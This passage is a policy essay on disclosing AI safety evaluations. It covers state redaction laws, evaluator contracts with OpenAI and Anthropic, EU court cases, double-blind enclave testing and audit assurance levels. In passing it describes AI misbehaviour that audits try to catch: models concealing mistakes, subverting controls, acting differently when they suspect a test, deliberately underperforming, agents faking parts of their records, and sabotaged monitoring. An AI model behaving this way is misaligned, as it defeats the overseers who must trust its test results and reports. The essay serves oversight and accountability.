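| Who paid | Larkfield gave us credits worth $60,000. Its support equalled 12% of our income last year. |
| Removed | Larkfield removed two paragraphs on how its safeguards work. Our conclusion does not depend on them. |
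| Developer's response | Larkfield says it has added a filter for hacking requests. We have not tested the filter. |

Without the uncertainty line, "12%, below our threshold of 20%" looks like a clear pass. The line on what Tern did not test stops Larkfield from presenting the study as proof that Lark 5 is safe from everyone. The last line shows whether an outsider has confirmed a repair or only the developer has reported it. Readers could easily miss that difference in the case of GPT-5.5.

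The same headings could serve as fields in a data file, so one document could meet Illinois's demand for machine-readable summaries and still be readable by people. Fixed headings would also make omissions easier to notice, because a blank space beside "Who paid" stands out more than a missing sentence. A developer could still fill the spaces with vague phrases, and Cochrane's experience suggests that many writers would ignore part of the list, so somebody other than the writer should check each summary before publication.

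Regulators could cheaply test whether readers understand the result. *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings* describes a trial at nine universities that would be easy to copy. Each student randomly received either a scientific abstract or a plain-language summary, with or without its conclusions, for one review with clear findings and another with uncertain ones. Regulators could give legislators' assistants and purchasing managers the two Zero Energy summaries and ask whether a customer with an ordinary account could have done what the models did. The correct answer is that the test does not show this. If most readers of a summary answer "yes", it needs rewriting.

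## What may a developer keep confidential, and who decides?

Larkfield, the fictional developer in the example summary, removed two paragraphs about how its safeguards work. Few readers would mind, because a description of a filter can help people get round it, but they might mind if Larkfield had removed the novices' scores. Developers usually decide for themselves whether to remove either kind of information. State laws let them redact documents without asking anyone first, and some contracts with evaluators let them remove anything that is not already public.

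### Commercial secrets and dangerous information

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI developer's trade secrets might include its mix of training data or a technique that makes training cheaper. If these leak, the developer bears most of the harm, because it loses an advantage over its rivals. Other information is dangerous no matter who owns it. A working jailbreak, or a list of the gaps in a monitoring system, could help an attacker harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

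One way to tell dangerous information from commercial secrets is to ask whether publication would still do harm if every rival already had the information. Publishing a jailbreak would, because criminals could use it, but publishing the cost of a training run would not. The difference affects how long a secret should last. Developers replace their models within months, so an old training recipe soon loses much of its value, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. The public's interest in understanding a risk can also outweigh a company's commercial loss, but it is a poor reason to publish something that would make the risk worse.

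Reuters reported in October 2026 that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the best evidence of whether a model has learned to hide its mistakes may be a record of what its training rewarded, but that record would also reveal part of how the model was built. To estimate how soon AI could design its own successor, an evaluator needs to see how much each new technique has sped up research, which rivals would also want to know.

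Anthropic gave both commercial and safety reasons for its redactions to METR's assessment of its research. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

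The safety argument is plausible but convenient, because withholding evidence also protects Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell which reason was behind any particular redaction. The argument also applies only to publication. A regulator does not train models, so giving it the missing evidence in confidence would not speed up a competitor unless the evidence leaked.

### The redaction clauses in three states

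The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use almost the same wording to let developers redact the documents they publish under those laws. The full text of California's law, SB 53, is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law | Same | Same |
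| Duty to explain | Describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same | Same |
| How long the developer must keep the removed text | Five years | Five years | Five years; the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years |
| Records the public cannot request from the state | Reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use, whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and internal-use assessments | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers |

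A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of these interests, which is a fairly strict standard on paper. But none of the three laws defines a trade secret, so developers and courts would have to rely on definitions in other laws. None of the three appoints anyone to check redactions before publication, either. The duty to justify each redaction helps readers judge what kind of evidence is missing, for example by telling them that a removed paragraph described a training method. The exception to this duty could be large, because METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

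New York's original bill, recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a trade secret and also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. It did not require developers to explain what they had removed, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. When legislators rewrote the bill to match California's, they required developers to explain their redactions publicly and removed the officials' access to the less redacted protocol.

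The loss of the privacy ground may matter in Illinois, where each audit report must list the people who worked on it. A developer could remove their names only if another law required it or if publishing them would endanger one of the listed interests, such as public safety.

The redaction clauses apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR's report on Anthropic was not one of these, so Anthropic had no legal duty to justify its redactions. Even in the documents that are covered, a developer can leave out an awkward result without explaining why, because SB 53 requires only a summary of the risk assessments, and omitting a result from a summary does not count as redacting it. The ban on misleading statements would cover only the worst omissions.

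An attorney general who thinks a redaction was unnecessary can sue. Legislation from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly penalizes failure to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework full of unjustified redactions is arguably not compliant. But the state would have to bring the case without having seen the redacted text.

Illinois has a better check on redactions, perhaps by accident. Its annual audit covers all of Section 10, including the redaction rules, and the developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. From 2028, an auditor could therefore tell readers whether the redactions in a company's framework were necessary. The auditor could not assess redactions to its own report, because the developer makes them afterwards, but the next year's auditor could.

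The exemptions from public-records law stop journalists from getting round a redaction by requesting the state's copy. California's constitution requires legislators to state the interest they are protecting when they limit access to officials' papers, as CalMatters notes in its digest of SB 53. New York's exemption for internal-use assessments cites the wrong section of the law, so a requester might be able to challenge it. In all three states, the public will instead get an annual report with anonymised totals of safety incidents, and officials must omit anything that would compromise a trade secret.

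### Can Illinois officials demand the full audit report?

If a court reads the Illinois General Assembly's Act literally, state officials probably have no right under it to see an unredacted audit report. The developer must already send a redacted copy of each report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A separate paragraph lets both offices request access to the report "with redactions" on the permitted grounds, which on this reading gives them only the copy they already have.

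The state could argue for a reading that gives officials more access. The Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two offices, so legislators must have expected officials to hold one sometimes. The state could also rely on the word "necessary", since a company may need to hide a training method from the public but has much less need to hide it from an office that must keep the report confidential. Public safety would also be a weak reason to withhold a passage from the emergency management agency.

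This argument has two weaknesses. The exemption might cover only copies that officials subpoenaed or that a developer handed over voluntarily. The paragraph on officials' access also refers to the same list of grounds that governs the public copy, and nothing suggests a shorter list for the state. Legislators who want officials to see nearly everything can write that into a bill, as they did in New York's original bill.

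If the literal reading is right, an auditor chosen and paid by the developer will see more than the state officials who enforce the law. The legislature could fix this by adopting the phrase New York abandoned and allowing officials' copies to omit only what federal law protects. The Act already contains the exemption that would keep those copies from the public.

### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

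Most external studies in 2026 did not fall under any of these redaction rules, so contracts determined what the public saw. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its agreements in November 2025. Under one of them, an evaluator may use its results in academic publications only if the use is non-commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand.

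The definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover models that OpenAI has not released, everything those models produce, and any work the evaluator creates by using them. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model, that finding is therefore confidential. This part of the definition stops applying once OpenAI releases the model, but the evaluator still needs approval to publish.

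OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause does not limit approval to those two reasons, so an evaluator would have little in the contract to rely on if OpenAI rejected a draft for being too critical. OpenAI has approved several substantial reports under its review process, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. This is decent evidence that it does not block everything, though outsiders cannot compare the approved reports with their drafts or count the reports that were never published.

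Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on the public version of OpenAI's technology, and it ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. Two years is a long time in AI, but a fixed limit is better than none. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A state that cannot get evidence from a developer might therefore get some of it from the evaluator.

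OpenAI also decides which outside findings to include in its system cards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said it reports assessors' findings there "where possible and relevant". An evaluator that wants to be sure readers see a particular result therefore has to be free to publish it elsewhere.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". In a public letter that month, also signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators asked for broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

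Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one developer could take its secrets to another. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have softened.

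Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions accurately, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said new evaluators would need its approval while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

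That practice has had at least one recent exception. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they could not independently disclose redactions to their public summary, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). They said this differed from some earlier evaluations and that they expected more openness in future. METR was also investigating the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI that summer, and it could mark the redactions in that report. The same evaluator therefore had different rights at the same company within a few weeks, and readers had to check the terms of each report to know whether a text with no marked redactions was complete.

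The companies' concern about leaks is fair, since an embedded evaluator might learn things worth billions of dollars to a rival. Technology companies also routinely restrict what their suppliers can disclose. But a rule against working for two developers at once would hurt a field with so few qualified evaluators, and it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

By the end of the autumn, the companies had largely conceded that established evaluators could reach and publish their own conclusions, but they still controlled the supporting evidence. A report can therefore satisfy a promise of "editorial independence" while giving readers almost no evidence for checking its conclusion.

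### How Apollo's agreement works

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire put the new promises into practice. Apollo, which described its terms in the most detail, will publish one report on whether training gave models a reason to subvert their controls, and another on whether models have tried to do so and whether OpenAI would notice. Both reports will also cover the questions Apollo could not assess.

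Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an early training run gave a model higher scores when it concealed its mistakes. The example is invented, but the terms in Mowshowitz's account of the agreement and in NPR's report would apply to it as follows:

1. OpenAI must have approved the engineer for interviews. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.
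2. Apollo cannot publish the claim just because the engineer made it. It can look for independent proof, for example in the training records, and publish the finding if it can establish it that way.
3. If it can't, Apollo may ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, in which the company confirms the information.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo must leave the claim out. It may still tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.
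5. OpenAI may then ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Interviews call for caution because the engineer might have misremembered the run or heard about it from someone else. An attestation also puts the company on record, which an engineer's casual remark does not. If OpenAI confirmed something false about a catastrophic risk, it might break California's ban on misleading statements.

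But both ways of publishing the claim depend on OpenAI, because the records also belong to the company. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". OpenAI would also learn from a request for an attestation that somebody had talked. If only a few approved employees knew about the training run, managers could probably guess who it was. Staff may be nervous because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers.

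The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. Unfavourable findings about training will usually rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could nearly always give an acceptable reason for redacting them. Apollo's main protection is therefore its right to describe the damage redactions do to its report. This right is an improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts, under which even the terms of the agreement were confidential.

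The other three agreements limit publication more through what the assessors can examine than through redaction. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

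Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of its content. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet. It said assessors can ask for more interviews and seek company statements about things they learn informally. It also describes the access as deep and, according to ITPro, hopes assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". This may all be true, but each safeguard OpenAI describes still requires assessors to ask the company. The first reports will show how often it agrees to their requests.

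### What readers can conclude from METR's Anthropic assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of a report with independent conclusions and heavily redacted evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data on how Anthropic trains its models, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In its summary of the redactions, METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reprints that summary in German.

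They don't have to rely on it equally for every conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists several figures that stayed public.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Scores for unreleased models, and METR's more detailed estimates |
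| A faster increase in computing power is not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident of this | METR's reading of internal data on training |
| AI is responsible for most of the speed-up | Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive | How METR weighed these estimates against other evidence |
| METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of possible obstacles, which Anthropic redacted |

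The doubling is the most credible of these conclusions. It comes with a number and a range, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's incentives are less clear, because fast progress might have pleased investors before its stock market launch that month but might also have alarmed regulators.

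METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, which is less precise than the benchmark figure. Even the low end would be a noticeable change. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions restricted how METR could present its detailed estimates, and that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. Readers cannot tell how much of the range reflects real uncertainty or how much of the argument is missing.

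Staff estimated that employees were 12 times as productive, yet progress had only doubled. They may have exaggerated, since the figures came from interviews and informal polls. Or AI may have made them much faster at tasks that were never the main constraint, so they still had to wait for computing power or the results of long experiments. If so, further gains in productivity might not speed up progress much. Readers would naturally look for the explanation in METR's analysis of obstacles, but Anthropic removed it.

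A careful reader could therefore accept that Anthropic's progress had sped up considerably, and treat the absence of major obstacles as the opinion of well-informed experts. This would justify asking Anthropic for more evidence, but it would be a weak basis for predicting when AI will be able to develop its successors without human help. If METR had not had the right to list the evidence it could not discuss, all four conclusions would have looked equally well supported.

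### How European courts have treated safety evidence

METR had no one to appeal to when Anthropic removed its evidence. In a similar conflict over documents held by a public authority, European law lets the authority decide what to release, but a court can overrule it.

In March 2019, the EU's General Court ruled on two requests for unpublished studies of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Companies had given the studies to EFSA, the EU's food-safety authority, for its assessment of the chemical. In *Tweedale v EFSA*, the researcher Anthony Tweedale wanted two toxicity studies used to help set the daily intake considered safe. In *Hautala and Others v EFSA*, four members of the European Parliament wanted the methods, results and discussion from studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA refused to release the parts they wanted, arguing that publishing them would harm the companies'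 commercial interests and that outsiders did not need them to check its assessment.

EU law normally lets an authority withhold a document that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires its release. For information about emissions into the environment, the law presumes that this public interest exists. The court held that the studies concerned such emissions, because using glyphosate means releasing it into the environment, and because the public has a right to know how emissions affect the environment as well as how large they are. The companies' commercial interests therefore could not justify withholding the studies, and the court annulled EFSA's refusals.

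*PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* concerned a clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The agency had decided to release the report with some passages removed. PTC, the drug's maker, wanted the courts to presume the whole report was confidential. The General Court refused in 2018, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld that decision in January 2020, although its legal adviser had recommended the opposite.

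Under *PTC*, a company that objects to publication must explain how releasing the information would specifically and actually damage its commercial interests, and the danger must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC had made general claims about its competitors without showing which passages would help them or how. Because it had not proved any harm, the courts did not need to weigh harm against the public interest.

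The glyphosate rule would rarely help someone seeking an AI safety study, since a model's answers are unlikely to count as emissions into the environment. The *PTC* test is more promising. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so a journalist could request a Model Report under the same access law. The Commission might refuse, because the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets and courts have let it presume that some other kinds of files, such as merger files, are confidential. Whether that presumption would extend to AI safety evidence seems unsettled.

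American legislators could write the same test into their redaction clauses. A developer would have to identify each passage it wanted to remove, explain who could use it and how, and convince an official who had read the full text. Anthropic might well have justified most of its redactions to METR's assessment. It would have had more difficulty with a passage that reported only how sure METR was, or that described an obstacle every competitor already knew about.

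The official would have to work quickly. PTC's case took more than four years, by which time a report on an AI model would be mainly of historical interest. A deadline of two or three weeks for each report would be more realistic, with the undisputed text published in the meantime. The official would also need technical help, since a lawyer could not easily tell whether a paragraph about reinforcement learning was a valuable secret or common knowledge in the industry.

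## Can findings be checked without exposing secrets?

Having an official read the full report before allowing redactions addresses only the developer's secrets. Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly their test questions. A developer that has seen the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means very little. Yet evaluators usually test a closed model by sending their questions to the developer's servers.

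### What each side needs to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem between a model's owner and its evaluator. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs information that the owner wants to keep from them. It is mutual when the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. Many proposed fixes address only one side of the problem. For example, a developer can let an evaluator inspect a model's internals on the developer's machines, which protects the model but lets the developer watch the evaluator's work.

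| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, the way the model generates answers, the exact version, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps secrets safe |
| Evaluator | Test questions, scoring methods | The exact version, a version without safeguards, the model's internals and word probabilities, facts about its training and data |

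A developer has a good reason to keep a model's weights secret, because anyone who steals them has the product. Some other reasons for secrecy are weaker. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company may hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims, or obscure a model's version so that it can submit one version for testing and sell another. Evaluators often need to know the training data and version to interpret a result. For example, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in code would be less impressive if its training data contained many similar drawings.

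Evaluators, like car inspectors, have reason to keep their tests secret from the companies they test. Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official emissions test, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. It can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

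There is also a case for letting developers watch. After METR, under an earlier name, audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from better access and information, even if they sometimes had to rediscover what the developer already knew. That seems right for a study lasting months, but an evaluator with three days wouldn't have time to rediscover much.

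### How the double-blind pilot worked

In July and August 2026, Google let two outside bodies, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), test a Gemini model in a way meant to protect both Google and the testers. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched it in January, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

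The pilot relied on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The hardware also computes a measurement, or fingerprint, of the code it has loaded. *Auditor in a box* explains that any change to the code changes the measurement, so someone elsewhere can check what is running, a step called attestation, before sending it anything secret. According to Google Cloud, a user can then send encrypted prompts that only the approved program can decrypt.

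Enclaves normally protect one customer from the company that owns the computer. Here two parties had to share an enclave, and each had secret code as well as secret data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the solution from the joint technical report *Double Blind Evals*, whose lead author is Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined. Each side breaks its code into pieces too simple to contain a trade secret. It may hide some sections, but those may use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can approve code it cannot read because that code cannot send the test questions out of the enclave.

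AVERI's test went roughly as follows:

1. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the code to run it. AVERI supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons.
2. Both sides submitted their code through OpenMined's PySyft software. Nothing could run until both had approved it, and they had to settle in advance who would receive the result.
3. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, on a single Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor that encrypted its memory. Attestation let the parties check the code before anything secret went in.
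4. The weights and the prompts entered in encrypted form, and the model answered the prompts inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and AVERI could not see the weights.
6. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers.

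Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute AISI that used GPT-2, a five-year-old open-source model, as a stand-in, and five rows of a public dataset as the "confidential" test. The 2026 trial was real progress because both sides put in assets they wanted to protect. It probably needed less than 5% extra computing, going by Nvidia's measurements, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and from people reviewing code.

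AVERI still had to take several things on trust. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source components was too much work, so some of Google's own code stayed in, and the partners could not check all of it. Outsiders also can't confirm that the enclave's operating system matches its source code by rebuilding it, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report, so an evaluator that suspected Google of cheating would have to rely partly on Google to rule it out. Both sides also relied on the chips' security. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says it is unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable.

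Attestation shows which code ran, but it does not by itself show that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. The model also still sees the questions hidden from Google, so a model that behaves better when it suspects a test can do so inside an enclave. Volkswagen's cars recognised the test by themselves, and Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about being tested.

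*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls Flash-Lite "frontier class", which is generous because the model was the cheapest and fastest in its family and had been on general sale for more than a year.

The partners published the method but no safety score. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenMined explained why when they announced the pilot. They may have seen it as a test of the technology, and the public would have learned little from a small-scale result for an old model. But the pilot shows that the parties, rather than the privacy technology, determine who sees a result. They decide this beforehand, and in AVERI's test the report went to Google. AVERI says it took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts computing credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

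### Different versions for different readers

Enclaves protect secrets during a test, but the evaluator must still decide afterwards how much of the study to show to whom. Under the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance for ISED, evaluators should publish as much as possible and withhold only datasets with hazardous content, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in training data. They should replace what they withhold with something useful, such as an account of how they wrote and checked the questions, or a few invented examples.

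The institute separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. The table shows how its advice might apply if Tern, the fictional evaluator, found a jailbreak in Larkfield's Lark 5. The regulator has its own column because it may need more information than other trusted experts do.

| Information | Public | Vetted experts | Regulator | Larkfield |
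|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the jailbreak worked, and how often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The jailbreak itself | No | If they work on fixing such flaws | Yes | Yes, at once |
| The test questions | Invented examples | If they need to check the test | On request | No |
| How Larkfield's filter works | In general terms | In confidence | Yes | Already knows |
| Limits, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

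Larkfield needs the jailbreak so that it can fix the flaw, but it is the last party that should see the questions.

Keeping some questions hidden also helps evaluators detect cheating. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on hidden ones of equal difficulty, it has probably trained on the published set. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators must withhold a large share of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate more training data.

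A public summary of a confidential review can be informative without giving much away. The security company NCC Group (2025) published one for its review of Private AI Compute, a Google system for handling users' data. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public summary. The summary lists what they excluded, including the phone apps and the confidential computing platform, so readers can see that the review did not cover part of the underlying security technology.

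A public summary can still mislead if nobody compares it with the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. Illinois requires neither. If the developer chooses the vetted experts, it may also leave out its harshest critics.

### Why publishing more may not be enough

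Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders would be badly informed even if a developer published a great deal. Some of the riskiest models may never be released. As systems grow more complicated, it becomes harder to tell from their final answers how they reached them. A capable model might also deliberately underperform in tests.

A public study can also be correct about one product but misleading about the company. A developer might guard its chatbot well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who took the weights could run them without any safeguards. An evaluator who tested only the chatbot would miss this. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an independent auditor needs confidential access to the whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far an audit can be trusted. Charnock's access levels, by contrast, describe only what an evaluator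 of a model receives.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could catch | What could still escape | Estimated cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries and some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial view of model internals, logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of tests | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
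| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

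The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its cost estimates are, by its own account, very rough.

The "could still escape" column is the most useful for readers. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a company could lie and still get a clean result. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and internal data, but it addressed one question rather than the whole company. The double-blind pilot used one small model and a fixed set of prompts, so it would hardly count as an audit even at the lowest level.

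Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access to evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is less strict, and only allows Apollo to tell readers that the company declined to confirm something.

### Does this just move trust to the auditor?

All this largely replaces a developer's unsupported word with an auditor's. This still helps, because an auditor usually has less to gain from a favourable verdict. But auditors can be careless or keen to be invited back, and a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether either affected it.

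A second auditor helps if it is independent of the first. If each auditor has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious problem, two working independently would both miss it one time in 25. But if the developer gives both the same incomplete evidence, they may well miss the same things, and the second adds little. In the Hugging Face investigation, a dozen teams reading only the first transcripts OpenAI supplied would probably all have missed that agents had successfully faked parts of their records.

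Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to oversee AI auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The AI body would set standards, have some audits repeated with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) similarly recommends that national authorities certify or accredit outside evaluators. People would still have to trust the new body, but a false verdict would survive only if several organisations with different funders all failed.

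Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of the need for trust, because they let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company would first publish a tamper-evident fingerprint of its model, then a proof that the model with that fingerprint has a certain property. Anyone could check the proof without an auditor. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties like fairness and privacy, but the proofs still need too much computing power for wide use. They also require a precisely defined property, so they can't show that a model is "safe enough to release" without a precise definition of that phrase.

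Enclaves offer a weaker guarantee but are more practical. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that verifiably ran typical safety benchmarks on the open model Llama-3.1. A reader could then be fairly sure that a score came from the stated test. The test might still be a bad one, since an attestation for ten easy questions can be as valid as one for 10,000 hard questions.

The sceptic's objection is more serious for some verdicts than for others. The public can reasonably accept a narrow claim, such as "the company followed its release procedure", without seeing the documents, because a second competent auditor with the same documents should reach the same answer. But experts could disagree about METR's judgement that it saw no major obstacle to faster AI research at Anthropic. Even a good auditor's word does not adequately replace published evidence for claims like that.

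### Which conflicts remain

The pilot comes close to resolving the conflict between a developer that won't hand over its weights and an evaluator that won't hand over its questions, but so far only for a model that fits on one chip. The largest models need many chips, and OpenMined and its partners name encrypted clusters as their next step. The enclave company Tinfoil (2026) has worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a design that would let auditors record and alter a model's internal activity while restricting what leaves the enclave. Tinfoil sells this kind of service, so it has a commercial reason to be confident in the design, but the design does address the deeper access that developers are most reluctant to give.

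Enclaves are poorly suited to open-ended investigation. In the pilot, both sides had to approve the code before it ran, which is fine for a fixed list of prompts. But investigators who read transcripts after an incident follow hunches, and they would need approval for each new search. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source language model inside the enclave to make repeated checks on a developer's practices. That would be more flexible, though METR's team found its own AI assistants credulous when they read the agents' transcripts. Staff interviews require a person the company is willing to let in. For these, Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

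An enclave can hide the data that goes into a calculation, but publishing the result can still expose a secret. If METR had analysed Anthropic's research inside one and concluded that a particular technique was behind the speed-up, publishing that conclusion would have helped rivals as much as it would have without the enclave. The realistic choice is to give such a finding to a regulator and tell the public only that it exists.

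A developer may also want to hide a result simply because it is embarrassing, and encryption would not stop it from doing so. The partners in the next pilot must agree in advance who receives the result, so they could also agree then to publish the score, whatever it turns out to be.

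## What can disclosure cost the researchers?

The details that help readers judge a safety score can identify the people who ran the test, their funders, and the employees who explained how the developer trained the model. Few of these people control what goes in the final report. In Illinois the developer redacts the audit report, so auditors will depend on the company they examined to keep their names private.

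### What a disclosure can expose

| What becomes public | Who might misuse it | How | Why readers might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
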